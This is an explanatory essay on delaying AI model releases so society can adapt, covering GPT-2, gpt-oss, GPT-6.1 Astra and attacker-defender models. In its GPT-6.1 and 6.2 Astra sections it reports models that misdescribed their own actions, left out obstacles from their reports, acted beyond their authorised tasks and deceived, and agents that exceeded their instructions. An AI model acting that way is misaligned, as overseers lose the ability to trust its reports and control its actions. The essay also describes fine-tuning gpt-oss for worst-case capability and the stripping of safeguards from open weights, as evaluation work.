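# Delaying an AI model's release to give society time to prepare

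## Why a developer might delay a release

After training an AI model, a company still has to decide who may use it, in what form and from what date. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the model does something useful, such as continuing a piece of text. The developer can offer hosted access, keeping the file on its own computers and answering requests sent over the internet. It can also release the model with open weights, publishing the file so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it.

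The main difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights is how much control the developer keeps afterwards. A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, block some requests, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's hard drive, and it cannot recall the copies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a small team with access to the weights can also cheaply remove some of the safeguards built into the model. Developers have also lost control of weights through leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta's language model Llama leaked a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

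A developer that could release a model may hold it back entirely for a time, or release it in stages, with smaller versions before larger ones, some users before others, or hosted access before weights. Developers intend to use the time between stages to reduce risk, for example by watching for malicious use and studying possible harms. There is no standard length for this period, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says serious research of this kind takes from several weeks to, occasionally, years.

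Delaying the release of an unaltered model helps only if the developer learns something that changes its decision, or if society becomes better able to cope with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats society's ability to cope as part of the risk calculation. On that view, the choice of release date is a safety decision, because the same capability can fall above or below the threshold of acceptable risk depending on how resilient society is that day.

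### The GPT-2 release of 2019

The first well-known attempt to act on this idea involved GPT-2, a language model that now looks very weak. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could produce a coherent page on a familiar topic about half the time, but it also repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI nonetheless withheld the full model. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites the concern that people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including misleading news articles, online impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

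It then released four versions of increasing size over nine months. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters; the figures below are its later ones.)

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners get the larger versions; researchers get a dataset of output from all four sizes, with some 250,000 samples for each model and setting |
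| August | 774 million | More than five groups have told OpenAI that they replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI releases the full weights and reports no strong evidence of misuse |

The last step came 264 days after the announcement, based on the date in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI said it was going slowly to study how people might misuse the model and to give others time to respond. In its May 2019 update, it wrote that staged release would let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next, while partners "in the AI and security communities" worked on society's preparedness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, described the same delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, to prepare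 for misuse and for society to adapt.

Research on misuse informed OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. They later asked people to rate text from three versions of the model on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version that was already public, and OpenAI said that this small difference made it more inclined to release. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four ideologies and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model, but neither did.

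The evidence that anyone used the time to prepare is thinner. OpenAI's closing post lists what OpenAI and its partners had learned, and offers a detector of machine-written text that OpenAI considered too weak to work alone. The post names no platform, newspaper or public agency that had changed its practice. One stated purpose of releasing the largest weights was to help others detect the model's output, so some of the preparation could only happen after the release. The last months of the delay probably protected very little, because Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters by August and other groups released models larger than GPT-2 during the autumn. OpenAI kept to its timetable mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

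The absence of visible misuse does not settle whether the delay worked. The slow release may have discouraged abuse, or the model may never have been capable enough to be worth abusing. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat and that a determined actor could build such a model without its help.

Some researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on fast.ai the day after the announcement, presented the case for release, which it said had so far received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know the right answer. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised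 it for hinting at dangers without backing up the hints. People outside a laboratory can prepare for a danger only if somebody describes it to them in some detail, so a developer that delays a release without explaining the danger does not help them prepare.

### What can change while a model waits

Bernardi and colleagues supplied the vocabulary that the GPT-2 debate lacked. They define adaptation as reducing the expected negative impacts of a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. Adaptation therefore takes the model and who has it as fixed, and changes the conditions around them. Similarly, in climate policy, governments cut emissions to limit warming and also build flood defences against the warming that happens anyway. Road safety is another precedent. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the same ideas, road deaths began to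 fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving reduced deaths without cars becoming slower.

The framework divides the path from a model to a harm into five steps. Somebody develops a capability, and it diffuses, meaning that various people get access to it. Somebody then uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use produces an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Capability-modifying measures act on development or diffusion. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse certain requests, or offer it only through a hosted service. Adaptation acts on the three later steps, through measures that Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively.

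Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing messages in bulk to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the state can make punishment a credible threat. Defence tries to make the messages fail once they are sent, through staff training, software that flags suspicious mail, and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. Remedy reduces the harm if the thief gets in. For example, the company can plant false documents among the real ones in advance, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files can't be sure which are real.

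The same three headings apply to election manipulation with synthetic media. Governments can criminalise it, and platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a human. Records of a photograph's origin help viewers tell real images from fake ones. In an extreme case, authorities can rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any would work well. But the examples show that most of the work would fall to personnel departments, courts, software vendors and electoral commissions, with little left to AI developers.

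Under this scheme, a staged release is a capability-modifying measure because it acts on diffusion. It protects people directly only while it lasts, and any protection after that has to come from adaptation carried out in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt. In that time, they say, society must identify and assess the risk, find and evaluate possible responses, then put them into practice and measure whether they work. They call the capacity to run this cycle resilience. A later work, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), tries to measure resilience through the underlying capacities and resources that seem likely to influence it.

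The cycle can stall at any point, and putting responses into practice seems slowest. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. A delay of a few months might be long enough to assess a model but do almost nothing to help a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years.

Developers have also recently delayed releases for a different purpose, to make their own repairs. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced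 models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic wants better systems for detecting and preventing misuse before it releases the delayed models. Delays like these are much easier to justify and to end, because they can succeed without anyone outside the company doing anything.

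### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that holding back dangerous AI indefinitely cannot work. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* was a response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts their premise that these people would use capable models to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that a single success could be catastrophic, but she disagrees with their solution.

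Her argument rests on the fact that, although the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast once somebody has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020; two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

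A policy can target the frontier, where only a few rich companies operate, or a fixed capability, which a growing number of developers can reach. The risk of misuse comes from fixed capabilities. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid can still do so after better models appear, and such a model becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with a few large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

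For a while after a capability first appears, only a few developers have it, and everyone else can see roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do. Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer and wants governments and companies to use it for defensive work. They could, for example, help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, build the best available models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers the list as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Many of these measures don't involve AI. She pressed this point further in *Helen Toner*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, where she complained that discussion focuses too much on whether AI tools favour attack or defence.

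Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to slow a capability's spread modestly, so that it becomes widely available later. She approves of the existing pattern, in which companies keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow some months or years later. The second is better forecasting, which doesn't require anyone to withhold anything. It starts the buffer earlier, because people can begin to prepare once they can clearly see a capability coming. She cites the trials in which companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and in 2025 she judged that forecasts were already clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices create known pathogens. Delaying a release helps only in the first way, and only to the extent that nobody else offers a substitute.

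Toner qualifies this argument in several important ways. If progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she is pessimistic about how the world would fare. Even for a single threat, defences might not be ready in time if the buffer is short or adaptation is hard. New techniques could also make models that are already widely available much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She also limits the argument to misuse. She writes that humanity has long experience of living with powerful tools in bad hands but none of living with machines more capable than itself, and she is far less hopeful that adapting over time would help there. Bernardi and colleagues go somewhat further and apply their three headings to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, with measures such as mandatory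 human oversight of high-stakes decisions. Those measures require institutions that still have the power to enforce them, so Toner's caution seems the better guide for the extreme cases.

For misuse, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that extra time will lead to protection. Toner herself said in the interview that a disaffected teenager can pick up a newly released model at once, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to work through old code and complicated machinery before they can install a defence. She expects a "dangerous transition period" even if AI favours defenders in the long run. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, finds the same imbalance in software. Early access gives defenders valuable time, but current AI speeds up finding flaws far more than it speeds up patching them.

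Supporters of delay answer that because defences take a long time to build, work on them should start earlier. Critics doubt that this work will start before dangerous capabilities are publicly available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* holds that open releases can strengthen a society's resilience in ways that closed ones cannot. If so, withholding a model may also slow the defences that the delay was meant to allow. The two sides disagree about whether delaying a release reduces the harm or only postpones it.

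## Waiting to learn and waiting to prepare

A developer may hold a model back to learn, because evidence gathered in the meantime could change its decision to release, or to prepare, because defences built in the meantime will make a later release less harmful. Companies tend to describe both as taking time for safety, and OpenAI gave both reasons for delaying GPT-2. The two purposes need different people to do different work, and a delay that serves one well can be useless for the other.

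### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure the gain from waiting to learn as the value of information. This is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the best expected payoff of choosing now:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\right] - \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here *a* is a choice, such as releasing or withholding the model, *u(a)* is its payoff, and *e* is a test result. The term before the minus sign is the developer's average payoff, over all possible results, if it sees the result and then makes the best choice it can. The term after the minus sign is its expected payoff if it has to choose without the test.

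Leaving aside the money and time a test takes, its value can't fall below zero, because a developer can always ignore the result. Its value is exactly zero when the same choice would be best after every possible result. Suppose a company would release its model whatever its tests found. Its expected payoff with the tests is the same as if it had released on the first day without them. The same reasoning applies to a company that would never release. The tests may be well designed and teach the company a great deal about its model, but they have no value for the release decision, and if they delay the release, the company bears any losses from the delay without a benefit to offset them.

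The idea that waiting has value in itself comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and the development can't be undone. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more later should weigh the loss of the option to preserve the area against the benefits of developing now, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion that year and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists now use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open.

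Publishing a model's weights, like building on a natural area, can't be undone. A developer that hosts its model can still withdraw it, so the developer can learn some things after release instead of before. The case for waiting to learn is therefore stronger for open weights, although withdrawing a hosted model doesn't repair harm people have already done with it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Releasing a model brings a benefit of 10. With probability 0.3 the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes harm of 50. Waiting causes a loss of 2, whatever happens during the wait. A perfect test would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Preparation would not reveal this, but it would cut the harm from 50 to 5.

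| Course of action | Payoff if the model is safe (probability 0.7) | Payoff if it is dangerous (probability 0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the test, then release only a safe model | 8 | −2 | 5 |
| Wait while others prepare, then release | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |

Without a test or any preparation, the developer's best choice is never to release, for a payoff of 0. With the test, it releases in the 70% of cases where the model is safe, for an expected payoff of 7. The value of information is therefore 7, or 5 after subtracting the loss from waiting. Preparation reduces the expected harm from 15 to 1.5, so releasing after preparation is worth 8.5, or 6.5 after subtracting the same loss, even though nobody has learned anything about the model.

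Once the defences are in place, the test adds nothing. Releasing a dangerous model then brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 5, so release is right whether the model is dangerous or safe, and no test result would change that. The test is also worthless if everyone already knows that the model is dangerous, and a developer that waits for it loses 2 and gains nothing. Waiting to prepare still yields 3 in that case, which is the net benefit of 5 from releasing with defences minus the 2 lost to the delay.

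Real tests miss some dangerous models. Suppose a test clears every safe model but also clears some dangerous ones. If it misses one dangerous model in five, the value of information falls from 7 to 4.6, which still justifies the wait. If it misses half, the value is 1, too little to justify the wait. If it misses 60%, the value is zero, because the developer would do better to withhold the model even after a clean result. A clean result would still make danger less likely, but not by enough to change the developer's choice.

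Preparation also has to reduce the harm far enough. If it reduced the harm only to 30, releasing afterwards would be worth 10 − 9 − 2 = −1, and the developer would do better never to release. The harm has to fall below about 27 before waiting to prepare beats never releasing, and below 10 before it beats waiting for a perfect test. Until preparation brings the harm below the benefit of release, which is also 10, the developer still needs to test whether the model is dangerous.

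### Telling the reasons apart

An outsider can often tell why a company is delaying a release by asking whether it would still wait if it already knew how dangerous the model was. If not, the company is waiting to learn. If it would still wait because hospitals or software vendors need time to protect themselves, it is waiting to prepare.

The two kinds of delay also differ in who has work to do. When a developer waits to learn, most of the work falls to its own evaluators and the outside reviewers it invites. Waiting to prepare depends on people the developer doesn't employ and often can't instruct, such as the maintainers of a widely used program or the staff of a bank's fraud department. If a developer announces a delay without giving outsiders a task or the information to choose one, it probably isn't waiting for them to prepare, whatever it says about society.

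The two kinds of waiting should also end at different points. A developer can stop waiting to learn when the test results are in, or when it becomes clear that no further result would change its mind. Preparation has succeeded when enough people are using the defence, which the developer can only establish by measuring uptake. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models release policies mathematically, recommends tying defender-first access to milestones such as tested patches and protected assets. A calendar date can be a deadline for either kind of work, but reaching it doesn't show that the work is finished.

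The absence of attacks during a delay is easy to misread. If a competent team spends a month trying to get a model to do something dangerous and fails, that is evidence that the model is less dangerous than feared. But if a model sits unreleased for a month and nobody uses it to attack a power grid, that is not evidence about the model, which attackers didn't have, or about the grid's defences, which may not have changed. OpenAI's grounds for ending the GPT-2 delay were readers' ratings and a lack of visible misuse, which concerned how dangerous the model was, not whether anybody was better protected.

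### gpt-oss: a delay for more tests

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in the summer of 2025. It gave no safety reason for the first delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off a launch planned for June because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he announced another delay. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," he wrote, adding that he wasn't sure how long this would take and that published weights can't be pulled back (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, also said that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes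 on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's post (Fortune, 2025).

Judging by the stated reason, the July delay was for learning. OpenAI and its reviewers were responsible for the work, and Altman didn't ask anyone else to prepare. He explicitly justified the delay by citing irreversibility, which is central to the 1974 argument.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's main test of gpt-oss. Developers had usually assessed open-weight models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests, which reveals little when anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. The altered model performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger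 threshold. On biological tests, it performed about as well as the best existing open-weight models, or marginally better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

Each comparison could in principle have changed the decision, because a model well above the High threshold might have been too dangerous to publish, and one far ahead of every substitute would have given attackers something new. CFG, a European think tank, also describes the tests as OpenAI's way of deciding whether to release gpt-oss. It notes that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since, so OpenAI was right to test the model without them.

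It is harder to establish which result would have stopped the release. OpenAI asked METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of the six was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

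Under the formula for the value of information, the tests had value only if some result could have changed OpenAI's choice. If OpenAI fixed thresholds in advance, the tests met that condition, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the thresholds. The review did improve the tests. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent points, and OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. But OpenAI had limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

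OpenAI had commercial reasons to release open models. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who warned that the company would lose influence and goodwill if it didn't court the open-source community. OpenAI had earlier said it wasn't releasing open models partly because Chinese firms might exploit its technology. Altman had given a competitive reason for publishing weights in an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board. He wanted to release a small language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and expected this to discourage similar releases and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. The email, reproduced by Willison (2026), came out in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman.

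That email shows that an open release can serve a company's competitive interests, though it concerned a different model and doesn't show why OpenAI published gpt-oss. The stronger those interests are, the worse a test result has to be before the company will hold back a model, which makes the testing less useful.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a delay for repairs

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after testing the model and finding the results unsatisfactory. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and in how it described its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

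Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed more details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. In some tests, the model described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor.

The evaluations before this decision were valuable because they changed what OpenAI did. Once it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was no longer waiting to learn whether the model was good enough, and Jain did not ask anyone outside the company to build defences against it. OpenAI needed to repair its own product, which counts as a change to the capability rather than adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme.

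Altman had given the same kind of reason earlier that month for the time OpenAI took to release the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, he said the company had needed longer to make sure that such a capable model was safe enough to release. The released version would help with code review and patching but refused advanced requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI had changed what users could do with the model rather than waiting for users to become safer.

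A delay for repairs should end when the fault is fixed, and the evidence that OpenAI fixed it is mixed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI scrapped that version to establish stronger safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, which found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This closely resembles one of the faults Jain had named in September. The new model may still be a clear improvement on the shelved one, since OpenAI's comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, but the results do not show that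 the repair was complete.

The September announcement could also help OpenAI politically. It came the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont reported that companies faced new pressure to account for how people might abuse their models. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions. Shelving a model could reassure officials and customers, but OpenAI also gave up a planned October launch in its main products, ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. When the successor appeared, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut, so OpenAI had strong reasons to keep the gap short. These motives are compatible with Jain's explanation, and nothing in the public record shows that they were the real reason instead.

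### When both reasons apply

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 comes closest to waiting to prepare. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in software before comparable tools became widely available. Even if Anthropic had known exactly how well the model could attack software, the wait would still have been useful, because the flaws would still have needed fixing. The people who maintain software had to do that work, and the useful measure of progress was how many systems they had patched. OpenAI had earlier held back Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, partly to give others time to adapt.

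Such a delay still depends on learning. Anthropic had to find out that the model was good at attacking software before anyone could sensibly prepare for it. Defenders learn from evaluations which threat to expect and roughly how serious it will be, so they don't spend the available time on the wrong defence. A result can therefore be very useful to defenders even if it doesn't affect the release decision. Suppose a company has already decided to publish its model, and then finds that the model is good at answering biology questions but weak at correcting laboratory procedures. The finding won't change the company's decision, but it may well change what a biosecurity agency does next.

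Preparing for a release can also help a developer learn about the model's dangers. When security teams try the model on their own systems, they see how it performs on old code and unusual configurations that a laboratory's tests leave out. A developer that collects their results learns more than it could alone, and may find that defenders need more time than it had assumed.

The two purposes conflict over how much to disclose. Evaluators have good reasons to keep details private, because a published test can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill in question, and a description of how to make a model dangerous may help someone do it. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level account of their training method and did not release the altered model. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. But their findings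 came out in August 2025, the month of the release, so people had almost no time to use them to prepare before the release.

METR conducted its review under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an early draft of the research, saying that such drafts are confidential. METR says that it did not change its conclusions, and a company may reasonably protect unfinished work. These terms suit a delay for learning, since the company making the decision sees everything, but they are poorly suited to a delay for preparation, because the people who most need to know what is coming are outside the agreement.

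The two reasons for waiting also conflict over when to release. A developer that is only waiting to learn should release as soon as it has a reassuring result. If defenders are only halfway through their repairs, they lose time they were counting on. The developer may have good reason to go ahead, for example because substitutes already exist and further delay would protect nobody. But if it said the delay was to give society time to prepare, it should explain why that preparation no longer matters.

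Commey points out that restricted access also protects a developer's subscription revenue, hold on users and stock of usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer with these incentives may restrict a model for longer than is best for society. The commercial benefit doesn't prove that the safety reason is false, and a developer can sincerely have both motives. Commey proposes keeping records of who received the model, how long they took to turn access into working protection, and when substitutes became available. Without these records, he argues, no one can tell a real head start for defenders from privileged access that never protected anyone.

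## How much harm a head start can prevent

For every month that a developer delays a release to let others prepare, it loses revenue and users go without the benefits. The delay is worthwhile only if defences improve enough in the meantime to prevent harm greater than these losses. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the best length of delay depends on how quickly defences improve and how much is lost by waiting.

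### A simple model of delay

Suppose attackers with access to a newly released AI model would cause harm of *h* = 10 a month if nobody had protection. Defences spread after the release, and the monthly harm is 10 times the share of people and systems still unprotected. That share shrinks with a time constant of 6 months, so 37% remain unprotected after 6 months and 14% after a year. If the developer releases the model at once, the harm eventually totals 10 × 6 = 60.

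People can also build defences before the release, though perhaps more slowly. Let *f* be the pace of defence before the release as a fraction of its pace afterwards. If *f* is 1, people prepare as quickly for a model they are expecting as for one that is already out. If *f* is 0, nobody does anything until the release. Waiting costs *c* = 4 a month. The total cost of a delay of *d* months is then

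$$C(d) = 60\,e^{-fd/6} + 4d$$

The first term is the harm that still happens after the release, and the second is the cost of the wait.

At the start of a delay, each month of waiting prevents *f* × 10 of later harm but causes a loss of 4. Some delay is therefore worthwhile only if *f·h* exceeds *c*, so here *f* must be above 0.4. Each further month prevents less harm than the one before, because fewer people remain to be protected. The developer should release the model when the harm prevented has fallen to 4 a month, which happens after (6/*f*) × ln(*fh*/*c*) months.

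| Pace of defence before release (*f*) | Best delay in months | Harm after release | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 48 | 11 | 59 |
| 0.4 or less | none | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Even in the most favourable row, the delay prevents 36 units of harm but causes losses of 22, for a net gain of 14. At *f* = 0.6 the net gain is about 4, and a developer that waited nine months instead of four would do slightly worse than if it had released immediately. Overestimating *f* is also damaging. If a developer assumes *f* is 1 and waits 5.5 months when *f* is really 0.2, the total comes to 72.

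The threshold of 0.4 doesn't depend on how long society needs to adapt. If the time constant were 12 months instead of 6, immediate release would cause harm of 120, and the best delay at *f* = 1 would double to 11 months. But *f* would still have to exceed 0.4 for any delay to be worthwhile. So someone who argues for a delay because hospitals or banks need years to protect themselves also has to show that these institutions would make progress on that work before the release.

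The model makes the simplifying assumptions that attackers can't steal the AI model early, that defences don't wear out and that attackers don't improve. It treats harm next year as equally bad as harm today, so postponing harm has no value in itself. It also spreads harm evenly over many small incidents, which makes it a poor guide to a danger that consists mainly of one possible catastrophe.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that no rival releases an equivalent model. Suppose *f* is 1 and a rival releases one after three months. Attackers can then start work whatever the first developer decides. If the first developer releases its own model the same day, the total is 48, only slightly worse than the 46 it had planned for. If it still waits the full 5.5 months, the total is 58, because the extra wait costs money and prevents no harm.

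A developer can influence *f* by how it arranges the delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines a similar problem: how long a public body should keep a newly found software flaw secret while the vendor writes a patch. It argues that the length of this protected period affects how quickly and how well the vendor does the work. By the same reasoning, a firm release date may raise *f*, while an open-ended delay may lower it by letting people put off their preparations.

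Repair capacity also limits how fast defence can go. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation's security work as a queue, in which newly found flaws arrive and staff fix them at a limited rate. If AI makes flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them, a backlog grows, and staff become worse at identifying the urgent ones. Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. Doubling repair capacity reduced the compromised share of the network, weighted by importance, to 0.66, while restricting the connections between systems left it at 0.83. These figures don't describe any real organisation. But the model shows that a better tool for finding flaws raises *f* only until repair staff are fully occupied.

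### A race between patch and exploit

The illustration assumes a pace of defence. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from a race between a defender and an attacker over software flaws. The race is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The laboratory moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender will have a new AI model before the attacker gets it. Choosing zero releases the model to both at once. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, which withholds the model from both for the whole 48-week game.

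The defender and the attacker then each attempt one step a week on one flaw. The attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model the player has. To protect anyone, the defender has to:

1. find the flaw;
2. write a patch;
3. test the patch;
4. ship it;
5. wait for users to install it.

The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. It can then attack every week, and each attack does damage in proportion to the share of computers that still lack the patch. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also learn where the flaw is by comparing the patched program with the old one.

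In Landolt and colleagues' model, AI doesn't shorten the time it takes to install patches. They used an industry figure of about 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw, and assumed that a ninth of all computers install the patch each week, so all of them have it after nine weeks.

They estimated the weekly chances of success for five AI models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A player with Mythos Preview, for example, has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in a week of trying, and an attacker who has found it has a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance, so the estimates imply these average times for a single flaw.

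| AI model that the player has | Attacker's average weeks to a working exploit | Defender's average weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the defender ships a patch, and another nine weeks pass before the patch is installed on every computer. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender ships the patch after ten weeks and the attacker is ready after twelve. This two-week lead is much shorter than the installation period, but some computers are already protected when the first attacks begin.

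### Why equal access doesn't help the defender

Landolt and colleagues first upgraded both the attacker and the defender from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. They measure the defender's welfare as a negative number that combines the damage it suffers with a small penalty for each action, on a scale where one week of attack on fully unpatched computers counts as 1. Welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

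Better AI helps the defender write patches sooner, but the first attack also comes sooner. Users still take nine weeks to install the patch, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more time to attack unpatched computers.

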